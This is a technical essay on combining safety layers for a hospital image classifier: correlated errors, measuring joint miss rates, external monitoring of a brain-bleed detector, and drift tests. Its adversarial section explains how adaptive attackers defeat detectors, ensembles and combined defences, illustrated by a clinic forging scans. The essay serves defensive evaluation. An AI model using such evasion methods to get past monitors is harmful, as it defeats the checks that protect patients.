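Each added detector helped less than the one before. Four different detectors were all wrong on the same 5.0% of objects, and adding a fifth reduced this only to 4.4%. If five detectors were each wrong on 20% of objects and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on the same object only about 0.03% of the time.

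Nagao and Machida tested all 35 groups of three from seven detectors and found that combining detectors did little to improve precision. The best group had a mean average precision of 0.593, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet, the best single detector. The images were simulated and all came from one virtual town, so the exact figures may not carry over to real roads.

Nagao and Machida suggest choosing a third detector that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two, but a detector can have low certainty just because it makes many mistakes. A team that has all the detectors' outputs can instead count the errors that each possible group of three shares.

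### Which differences in training help most

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) examined what makes image classifiers' errors differ by comparing 82 ImageNet models with a standard network, ResNet-50. Most comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't explain the results.

They measured how often exactly one of the two models was right. This share grew as they changed more about the training, in this order:

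1. the random starting weights
2. training settings, such as the learning rate
3. the architecture
4. the training objective
5. the dataset.

The models that differed most from ResNet-50 often had both a different training objective and a different dataset, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Combining models could improve accuracy substantially. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of images correctly, and ALIGN, which learned from a huge collection of images and captions, classified 75.5% correctly. Together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, a model related to ALIGN, did better than ResNet-50 on images of man-made things but worse on images of nature.

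Even a much weaker model could help if its training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. But such a weak model would raise far too many false alarms if every disagreement triggered a rejection. The hospital could instead use the model's probabilities as one signal among several.

These results fit the evidence on mixed architectures and pathology models in the section on ensembles. When choosing a second model, the hospital should therefore weigh the source of the model's training data more heavily than its architecture.

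### Different vendors can sell similar mistakes

Buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
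|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

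The share of joint errors on which two models give the same wrong answer is useful for judging a checker, because a checker misses an error only if it repeats the main classifier's wrong answer. Suppose a classifier has four possible answers and a checker is also wrong on 40% of the classifier's errors. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the checker misses 24% of the classifier's errors. If the checker picked among the three wrong answers at random, it would miss about 13%. The measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong, so anyone using it would need to count that too.

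Many models can also share the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect all 37 to fail on fewer than one question, even if each model got 70% of the questions wrong. Some of the 160 may have had incorrect official answers, and the models may have been right on those. The errors that every layer misses are therefore a good place to look for incorrect labels.

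Checks of different kinds may share fewer misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured stacked checks on AI agents and found that learned judges shared many misses, while the misses of a rule layer and a judge were close to independent.

None of these studies measures how often an ensemble, an anomaly score and an output check all miss the same error. SPROUT's importance values don't show this either, because they don't identify which errors each signal misses. The three safeguards would plausibly share fewer misses than three similar networks, but the hospital would have to measure this itself.

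### How to measure the overlap

The hospital first needs a set of scans with reliable labels. It runs the main classifier on them, keeps the wrong predictions and records which layers catch each one, using the same cutoffs as in deployment. The joint miss rate is the fraction of these errors that no layer catches.

The labels must come from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes as the layers. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, because this misses any error they share. Using a language model to supply the labels creates a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake itself. For the hospital, suitable labels might come from surgery or from radiologists who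 haven't seen the system's output.

Measuring the joint miss rate also requires many errors. If the true rate is q, the probability of seeing no joint miss in n errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 errors and a q of 1%, this is about 5%. So if the hospital finds no joint miss in 300 errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about 1%. For n errors with no joint miss, this upper limit is about 3/n.

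A good classifier rarely makes errors, so collecting 300 of them can take a lot of labelling. The table shows the numbers needed if no joint miss is found.

| Upper limit on the joint miss rate | Errors needed | Labelled inputs, 2% error rate | Labelled inputs, 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |

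The limit on the joint miss rate applies only to wrong predictions. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of inputs and the layers together miss fewer than 1% of those errors, then fewer than 0.02% of all inputs lead to a wrong prediction that gets through.

Small samples can hide a strong correlation. If two layers each miss 10% of errors and their misses correlate at r = 0.4, their joint miss rate is 4.6%. A sample of 50 errors would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing no joint misses. With 300 errors, the hospital would expect about 14 joint misses at that correlation and 3 if the layers are independent. If it sees exactly 3, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For these two layers, that range rules out an r of 0.4 but not an r of 0.2.

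The hospital could find errors faster by choosing scans it expects to be difficult. This is a good way to discover which weaknesses the layers share, but it will probably overestimate the joint miss rate on ordinary scans, because difficult cases are more likely to get past every layer. To estimate the overall rate reliably, the hospital needs a random sample, or one in which it knows how much it overrepresented each type of scan and can correct for this.

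No practical amount of testing can show that a system almost never fails. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates. If three layers each miss one error in a hundred, the claim that together they miss only one in a million rests on that assumption, and testing the claim directly would take about three million errors. Even a good estimate from ordinary errors may not hold under attack, because an attacker can look for inputs that get past every layer.

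## Testing the layers against deliberate attack

Suppose a dishonest clinic sends altered scans to the hospital's system to make it report gallstones in healthy patients, so that the clinic can bill for operations. The layers together miss 1% of ordinary errors. If each altered scan that fooled the classifier had an independent 1% chance of passing the layers, the clinic would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through with 300 such scans. A clinic that knows how the layers work can do much better by searching on its own computers for an altered scan that passes and submitting only that one. Its success then depends on whether such a scan exists and can be found, and hardly at all on how rare it is.

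An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Most research on them uses small photographs and handwritten digits.

### What counts as a fair test

The result of a test depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three attackers with different levels of knowledge, all of whom have access to the main classifier.

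| Attacker | Knows what type of detector protects it | Has the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No | No |
| Partly informed | Yes | No |
| Fully informed | Yes | Yes |

An *adaptive attacker* knows the layers and shapes inputs to pass all of them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete. If the team changes the defence in response, it needs a new attack on the new version. The paper compares the final attack to evaluating a model on its test data, which loses its value if developers keep adjusting the model afterwards.

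They also recommend scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. Suppose one attack fools the system on 50 of 100 scans, and a different attack fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone fails on half of the scans, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all 100.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than people had believed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use, partly because some of the original tests used weak attacks. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

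Results for two of the detectors show how large the gap between attackers can be. One detector retrains the classifier with an extra class for altered images, and the other uses a separate network to recognise them. The table gives results on handwritten digits. *Distortion* is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, so a higher figure means the attacker had to change the image more. Without a detector, the average distortion was 2.05.

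| | Extra class | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, unaware attacker | 98.5% | 98% |
| Attacks that succeed, fully informed attacker | 100% | 100% |
| Average distortion, fully informed attacker | 2.26 | 2.31 |

The detectors forced a fully informed attacker to change the image only about 10% more, but a hospital that had tested only with unaware attackers would have concluded that they stopped nearly everything. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detectors did badly even against unaware attackers, with a false-alarm rate of 40% when they caught 70% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on results from handwritten digits alone, because digits seem easier to defend than photographs.

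They also found that the most obvious way to set up an attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security, especially when the people who built the defence also designed the attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them, even though the developers of each had tried to test it against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The hospital can use a standard set of attacks to rule out weak layers, but passing such a test doesn't show that the layers are secure. To test their security, it needs people who will study its particular layers and try to defeat them.

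### Combining weak defences

A natural response is to combine several weak detectors and hope that no input can fool them all. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea on three combinations:

- *Feature squeezing* runs the classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. It raises an alarm if the predictions differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
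- An ensemble of specialists pairs a general classifier with networks that each handle only some of the classes. It treats low agreement as a warning.
- The last combination uses three detectors that different teams had built separately, and rejects an image if any of them objects.

In its original tests, feature squeezing reached 99.74% accuracy on an equal mix of ordinary and altered images, but the attackers did not know about the defence.

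He et al. used adaptive attacks and measured the average distortion needed to get past each defence. They drew 100 test images from each dataset and kept those the classifier classified correctly. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Images | Undefended | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
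| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing and the specialist ensemble failed on every image. In the specialist ensemble, all the relevant networks predicted the same wrong class, so its confidence was as high as possible.

The three detectors raised the distortion by about 60%, but from a tiny starting point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a distortion of 0.18 is equivalent to changing each value by less than one of its 255 steps. The 81% increase for the specialists may overstate their benefit, because the attacks on them had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, whereas the undefended figure seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong class, which is easier.

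On CIFAR-10, fooling feature squeezing took less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone, probably because the search for the smallest change worked better against feature squeezing. Adding smoothing probably didn't weaken the system, since an image that passes the combined check must get similar predictions with and without colour reduction, and so will usually fool the colour-reduced version as well. All these figures are the smallest distortions the researchers *found*, and a better attack could lower them.

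He and colleagues suspected that combining detectors helps so little because images that fool one detector often fool the others. They tested this with the three separately built detectors. One examines the image, another the classifier's internal layers, and the third measures how typical the final features are.

| Attack aimed at | Also fools image detector | Also fools layer detector | Also fools feature detector |
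|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feature detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The overlap explains only part of the result. If the hospital tested the combination with attacks aimed at the feature detector, the image detector alone would catch 79% of them, and the combination would look quite strong. But an attacker who aims at all three doesn't have to rely on overlap, because they can adjust thousands of colour values and each detector adds only one more condition that those values must satisfy. Even a low joint miss rate on ordinary errors therefore gives little assurance against deliberate attack.

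### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it appears. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

The proof treats the main classifier and its layers as one system that can either output a class or reject the input. The system is robust at distance ε for a scan if it classifies the original correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within that distance. Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

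Suppose the system is robust at distance 8, and someone alters a scan by 4. If the system accepts the altered scan, its answer must be right. If it rejects the scan, a slow program can search all the images within distance 4 of the altered scan until it finds one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because the original scan is within that distance. Any image the program finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the system must have classified it correctly, and the program can output that class.

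The same relation holds for error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111, but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of the two is nearer.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at distance ε/2, a system can reject an input whenever the classifier assigns a different class to some image within ε/2 of it. This makes the system robust at distance ε, but it also rejects ordinary images close to a boundary between classes.

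The search in the first construction is usually far too slow to run on a neural network, so this isn't a practical way to build a robust classifier. It is mainly useful for testing whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a vendor claims that its detector protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8 brightness steps per colour value. If this is true, there is also a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that gets 90% right despite changes of up to 4 steps. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data got about 79% right.

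He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely broke many of the detectors. Detectors with mathematical guarantees did better on the test. One for CIFAR-10 had a provable error rate within 3% of the rate the reduction gives when applied to the best guaranteed classifier.

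The theorem doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, since a very slow but highly robust classifier could exist. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to gain this robustness. The amount of training data seems to be what limits robust classifiers, and the reduction needs no more data than the detector already used. This is a good reason to doubt the claims, but it depends on the state of the field, so anyone using the test should compare a claim with the best classifiers available at the time.

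The theorem applies to the hospital's whole set of layers, regardless of their number or the adjudicator that combines them. But the comparison with published classifiers assumes that the system's only input is the image. If the patient's record shows that she has no gallbladder, the system can reject "gallstones" however the clinic alters the pixels. An output check based on evidence that the attacker can't alter could therefore offer protection that another detector using the same scan probably couldn't.

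### Combinations that did better than their parts

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, offer some evidence in favour of combining detectors. They trained four small networks, each to recognise a different type of attack, and combined their outputs into one probability that an image had been altered:

q = Σ wₖ qₖ

Here qₖ is the probability from detector k, and the weights wₖ change from image to image. The method chooses the weights to keep the combined probability from straying too far from any one detector's, since the attacker may have used the attack that detector recognises. A single strong alarm therefore counts for more than it would in a plain average. If three detectors give a probability of 10% and one gives 90%, a plain average is 30%, but this method gives 50%.

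The test was demanding because a detector succeeded on an image only if it caught every attack on that image. This requirement lowers the AUROC. If a detector gave random scores to an ordinary image and to 12 altered versions of another image, all 12 would score higher than the ordinary one only about 8% of the time, so an AUROC below 50% can still be better than guessing.

The combination often did very well against attackers who ignored the detectors. Against 13 simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10 images, it reached an AUROC of 88.9%, compared with 9.4% for NSS, an established detector that looks for unnatural image statistics. NSS was slightly better against some weaker attacks. Adding a different kind of detector could also help. When Granese and colleagues added feature squeezing, the AUROC on one difficult attack rose from 53.4% to 86.4%.

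Adaptive attacks on the classifier and all four detectors removed most of this benefit. In one of the worst cases, AUROC fell from 95.9% to 36.5%. The team then retrained the four detectors on examples of adaptive attacks and repeated that test.

| After retraining | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single detectors | 26.3% to 36.2% | 96.5% to 99.6% |
| Combination | 54.6% | 73.0% |

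The combination was clearly better than its best member, so He and colleagues' results don't show that combining never helps. But no hospital could use a layer that rejects 73% of ordinary scans. The attacks in this test could also change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which a person would probably notice. Granese and colleagues don't say whether they rebuilt the attacks against the retrained detectors, as a fully adaptive test would require.

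### Malware, network traffic and spam

Images may be an unusually easy target because an attacker can change any pixel freely, while someone who alters malware has to keep the program working. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested 12 classifiers against 15 attacks on five security datasets, including network intrusions, malware and Twitter spam. Three of the classifiers were ensembles: one of neural networks, one of decision-tree models and one that mixed the two.

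The ensembles didn't reliably resist attack. An attacker who could adjust the mix of attack methods to suit the target succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble. On network intrusions, one attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against a single decision tree, 50.9% against the tree ensemble and 13.7% against a random forest. The ensemble was much stronger than the single tree but much weaker than the best single model of the same general type.

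Zhang, Liu and Dong had more success with *adversarial training*, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. They adjust how much of each attack to include so that the classifier resists as many attacks as possible at once. The table compares how often the classifier withstood the adaptive attacker after this training and after two simpler versions.

| Data | Equal mix of attacks | Strongest attack on each example | Optimised mix |
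|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 4.9% | 3.9% | 98.2% |
| Twitter spam | 38.7% | 45.3% | 82.3% |
| Malware | 14.7% | 0.6% | 91.0% |
| Encrypted malware traffic | 48.7% | 55.3% | 83.3% |

In every case, the figure for the adaptive attacker equals the lowest figure for six standard attacks, which also supplied the training examples. The test therefore shows only that the classifier resists the best of six attacks it has already seen. An attacker who designed a new attack for this classifier might do much better, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the thirteen defences they examined.

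Most of the attacks also changed lists of measured features instead of actual files or network traffic. Zhang, Liu and Dong acknowledge that this can't fully replace tests on real files, and that some features are much harder for an attacker to change than others. They ran one test on actual Windows programs, in which the strongest attack cut a malware detector's detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. That detector was a single network, so the test doesn't show how much harder an ensemble would have made the attack.

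### Attackers who know less

Most of these tests assume a well-informed attacker, but many real attackers may know far less. The dishonest clinic might not know that the hospital uses an anomaly score, let alone have a copy of it. If so, the tests with unaware attackers may be closer to what the hospital will face, and the safeguards did very well in some of them.

However, an attacker can do a lot of damage without knowing the layers. The 13 simultaneous attacks that defeated NSS were all existing methods that used no information about the detector. Carlini and Wagner also report breaking detectors without access to the detectors' trained parameters. This is possible because adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning an input built to fool one model also fools another that does the same task. An attacker who can train a similar detector may therefore not need access to the hospital's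 detector.

How well attacks transfer varies widely. In one network intrusion test, Zhang, Liu and Dong built attacks using an equal mix of substitute models. These succeeded about 60% of the time against the tree and mixed ensembles, but less than 10% against the ensemble of neural networks. When the attacker could adjust the mix, the average success rate across the targets was over 50%. Keeping the layers secret may therefore help, but the hospital can't assume this without testing attacks built on substitute models.

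Layers can also make an attack harder in ways that these experiments don't measure. If the clinic has to test its altered scans on the live system, each failure goes to a radiologist. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would need 100 attempts on average, and 99 rejected scans would give the hospital a good reason to investigate the clinic. This protection disappears if the clinic can buy the same product and practise on its own copy. When choosing a layer, the hospital should therefore consider who else can obtain it, as well as how many errors it catches.

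## Running the layers in a working system

Researchers tested most of the layers described so far on stored data rather than in live use. In a hospital, a layer prevents harm only if someone properly handles the predictions it rejects, and it has to keep working as patients, scanners and software change. One of the more detailed studies of these problems concerns a monitor for a commercial detector of brain bleeds.

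### Checking a closed product from outside

The detector looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it, but its maker doesn't disclose its architecture or training data. The detector reports only whether there is a bleed and which slices look suspicious, so a hospital has no probability to use as a confidence score. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which checks the detector without access to its internals. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025, but the counts below come from the May preprint.

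EMM consists of five networks with different architectures, which the Stanford team trained on 18,370 scans from a public competition to detect bleeds. Each network outputs a yes or no for whether a scan shows a bleed. The agreement level is the share of the five that give the same answer as the product, and it determines how much confidence the radiologist should have in that answer.

| Product's answer | None agree | One or two agree | Three or four agree | All agree |
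|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | Decreased | Decreased | Similar | Increased |
| No bleed | Decreased | Similar (also for three or four) | Similar | Increased |

When the rating is "decreased", the radiologist sets aside the product's answer and reads the scan as usual. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of responses as proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look or seeking a second opinion.

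The test used 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The product was wrong on 592 of them.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that EMM failed to detect an error in only 4% of cases. The 138 undetected errors are just under 5% of all scans but 23% of the product's errors. In 117 of them, the product and all five networks missed a bleed, and the radiologist would have seen "increased confidence" beside the wrong answer.

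Most of the other 454 errors would not have triggered an alarm either, because one or two dissenting networks are often not enough to reach "decreased". The published accuracy gains imply that only about 120 of the 592 errors reached that level. If we count only "decreased" as a rejection, the miss rate is about 80%.

### How the share of bleeds changes the result

Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate departments where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. The widely quoted 38% gain is the relative increase in the share of positive answers that are correct when 5% of patients have a bleed. The counts above imply that about 46% of positive answers would be correct in that case, and that reviewing the flagged ones would raise this to about 63%.

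The study reports its gains as a percentage of the product's accuracy on positive or negative answers, but its false-alarm figures appear to be shares of all scans. The table gives both as approximate numbers per 10,000 scans.

| Scans with a bleed | False positives caught | False alarms on positive answers | Missed bleeds caught | False alarms on negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 of 260 | 90 | 230 of 1,210 | 110 |
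| 15% | 100 of 320 | 45 | 110 of 610 | 130 |
| 5% | 110 of 360 | 15 | 40 of 200 | 140 |

Alarms on positive answers become more useful as bleeds become rarer, because more of the positive answers are wrong. Alarms on negative answers become less useful, and Fang and colleagues found a net benefit from them only at a prevalence of 30%. But they weighed the percentage gain in accuracy against the percentage of false alarms, as if an unnecessary review did as much harm as a missed bleed. At a prevalence of 5%, radiologists would review about 180 flagged negative scans and find about 40 bleeds, which is worthwhile if missing a bleed does more harm than five extra readings.

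A hospital should measure its own share of bleeds before it chooses cutoffs. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey associates the 30% figure with emergency departments, but the preprint's count for the second half of 2024 was 6.5% for emergency patients and 34.8% for inpatients.

The retrospective study used scans that the hospital had already collected, so it didn't measure whether radiologists noticed the alarms, how long the extra readings took or whether patients did better. The team also seems to have chosen the cutoffs using the same scans it tested them on, which would make the results look better than they would on new scans. The product may have been trained on the same public competition data as EMM, which would make shared errors more likely, but its maker hasn't disclosed whether it was. Fang and colleagues also reported in a 2026 brief that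 performance differed by gender, age and race.

### Where a rejected case goes

Radiologists were already reading the brain scans, so they could respond to EMM's alarms. A system that acts on its own needs a fallback, and the right fallback depends on how much time is available and what harm a missing answer would do.

| Fallback | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A radiologist reads the ultrasound scan | Limited time, and people make mistakes too |
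| A simpler model | A geometric algorithm takes over obstacle detection | It does less and may share an input fault |
| A safe default | Railway signals turn red | Stopping has costs and isn't always safe |
| A delay | A technician repeats the scan with another probe | The patient may get worse while waiting |

The fallback should not depend on whatever caused the rejection. If a damaged probe produced the rejected scan, repeating the scan with a working probe would help more than giving the same image to a simpler model or a radiologist.

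Some situations have no safe default. The drone described earlier, for example, came down by parachute after its monitor rejected the only safe landing site. If the best fallback would do more harm than an occasional wrong answer, the layer should record its alarm without blocking the prediction.

### How review capacity limits the cutoff

Suppose the hospital performs 400 ultrasound scans in an eight-hour day, and one radiologist reads the rejected ones at an average of six minutes each. She can read at most 80, or 20% of the total. The table combines this limit with the error counts from Gogulapati's experiment in the first section.

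| Share rejected | Scans for review per day | Share of her day | Wrong predictions passed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 50% | 11 |
| 20% | 80 | 100% | 4 |
| 30% | 120 | 150% | 2 |

The hospital can't choose the 30% cutoff without a second radiologist. Even 20% won't work in practice, because scans don't arrive at regular intervals. For one reader with random arrivals and randomly varying reading times, the average time from rejection to result is

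T = s / (1 − u)

Here s is the average reading time and u is the share of her day that the work fills. The average is 12 minutes at 50%, 30 minutes at 80% and two hours at 95%. If some rejected scans are urgent, the practical limit may therefore be about 16% of scans rather than 20%.

The same calculation shows why the hospital needs a plan for overload. If a new scanner raises the rejection rate from 10% to 25%, 100 scans a day will need review and at least 20 will be left over. Staff under pressure may then raise the cutoff until the queue disappears, which lets through more errors just when the classifier is least reliable. The hospital should decide in advance which cases come first and when doctors stop using the classifier.

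A loose cutoff takes little review time but may catch very few errors. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes another brain-bleed detector. A confidence threshold of 60% would have sent 73 more scans (2.46%) to a radiologist and reduced missed bleeds from 19 to 16.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All these calculations assume that the reviewer is right. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would label every flagged scan correctly, so the reported accuracy gains are an upper limit. The group's 2026 brief lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, among the concerns about such tools.

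Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In the 5% example, EMM flags about 40 missed bleeds and 140 correct negative answers. If radiologists recognised 80% of the bleeds and wrongly reported a bleed in 5% of the patients without one, they would correct 32 errors and introduce 7 new ones. The net gain would be 25 instead of 40. These rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own by adding scans with known diagnoses to the queue.

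Hiding the classifier's answer until the radiologist has recorded her own may also help. This keeps her from simply agreeing with it and gives the hospital an independent label for checking the layers.

### Why cutoffs and detectors go out of date

A cutoff is chosen on old data, and its effect changes when the data change. Suppose an anomaly score follows a bell curve for correct predictions, and the hospital sets the cutoff to reject 5% of them. If a new scanner raises all the scores by half a standard deviation, the same cutoff rejects 13%. A rise of a full standard deviation increases this to 26%, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Lower scores would trigger fewer alarms, a change staff are less likely to notice.

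Updating the main classifier can cause a more abrupt failure. Retraining can change what each feature represents, which makes a Mahalanobis detector's stored class centres misleading. In the earlier example, the gallstone centre was (10, 4), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If retraining swapped the two features, a typical gallstone scan would land at (4, 10). The old detector would give it a squared distance of 9 + 144 = 153 and reject it, even if the new classifier worked perfectly.

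A failure that large would be obvious within an hour. A smaller update might shift the features enough to double the miss rate without visibly changing the number of alarms. The table lists what the hospital should redo after each update.

| Part of the system | Work after an update |
|---|---|
| Confidence score or energy | Choose a new cutoff |
| Distances in the classifier's features | Recompute the stored features or class centres, then choose a new cutoff |
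| Separate checking model or autoencoder | Keep it, but measure its catch rate again |
| Output rule | Keep it, but measure its catch rate again |
| Trained adjudicator | Retest it, and retrain it if its results have changed |

The hospital also needs to remeasure the joint miss rate, because the new classifier will make different errors. If the product is closed, the hospital should ask the vendor for notice of every update and run the same set of labelled scans through the classifier before and after each one.

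### Testing batches instead of single scans

Some harmful changes are invisible in any single scan. Suppose 10% of the scans in the original test were of children, and the classifier is wrong on 3% of adults and 10% of children. Its overall error rate is 3.7%. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the share of children rises to 60%, the error rate rises to 7.2%. Each child's scan still looks like some of the training data, so there is no reason for its anomaly score to be high.

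A *batch test* compares a group of recent inputs with a group of old ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated changes such as added noise, missing classes and adversarial examples, and gave the tests between 10 and 10,000 new images. The best approach ran each image through an already trained classifier and used a statistical test to compare the outputs for the two groups.

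For the hospital, this would mean comparing the distributions of its three class probabilities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scans with a predicted probability of at most x for a given class. If 30% of the old scans and 45% of the new ones have a gallstone probability of at most 20%, Z is at least 15 percentage points. With three classes, the hospital would run three tests and divide the permitted false-alarm rate of 5% among them. An alarm would then require Z to exceed about 10 points with 500 scans in each group, or 22 points with 100, so a Z of 15 points would raise an alarm only with the larger groups.

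*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) reports batch tests on 130,486 retinal images from a Californian screening dataset. The classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It caught between 50% and 79% of cases needing referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could greatly affect the share of cases it caught.

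The test that did best trains a second network to distinguish old images from new ones. If the network does this better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the two groups differ. The table shows how often this test detected a simulated change after training on 1,000 images.

| New images come only from | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
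| Scans of merely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

False alarms alone would produce a rate near 5%, so the test didn't detect the change to women. With 30,000 training images, its detection rate reached 79%. Missing this change would have done little harm, because the classifier caught 66% of referable cases in both men and women.

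Koch and colleagues also tried the method that Rabanser and colleagues had found best, but it detected most changes less well than a newly trained network did. It can detect a change only if the main classifier's outputs change, whereas a new network can learn any visible difference. However, it needs no training on the new images and may raise fewer alarms about differences that don't matter to the classifier. A hospital could run it every week and use the more sensitive test occasionally.

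An alarm from either test shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the classifier has become worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the images that the second network most confidently identifies as new, then checking the main classifier's accuracy on them. If its accuracy is low, the change is probably harmful. The hospital should also label a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

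False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test would raise two or three a year even if nothing had changed, and a daily test about 18. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Designers set the limits of that range to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible. These charts usually need the true diagnosis soon after the prediction. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* considers them unsuitable for breast cancer detection for this reason, and compares distributions instead.

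### What organisations do and what the law requires

There is little evidence from working systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications. Only 13% evaluated monitoring in an industrial setting or with practitioners, while 53% relied on laboratory tests or similar academic work and 24% had no real evaluation.

Most of the monitoring described in the reviewed publications tracks accuracy or changes in the data. Only a handful of the publications compare the deployed model with a second one trained for the same task. Several report that engineers had to set thresholds by hand, but only one lists preventing alert fatigue as a goal. The review excluded papers that only present a new detection method and all work on large language models, so it may undercount layers like those described here. Still, it gives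 little reason to think that many organisations combine several layers and measure how often all of them miss the same error.

Fang and colleagues write in a 2026 brief that most monitoring in radiology still consists of checking small, hand-labelled samples after the fact. They recommend that policymakers consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment.

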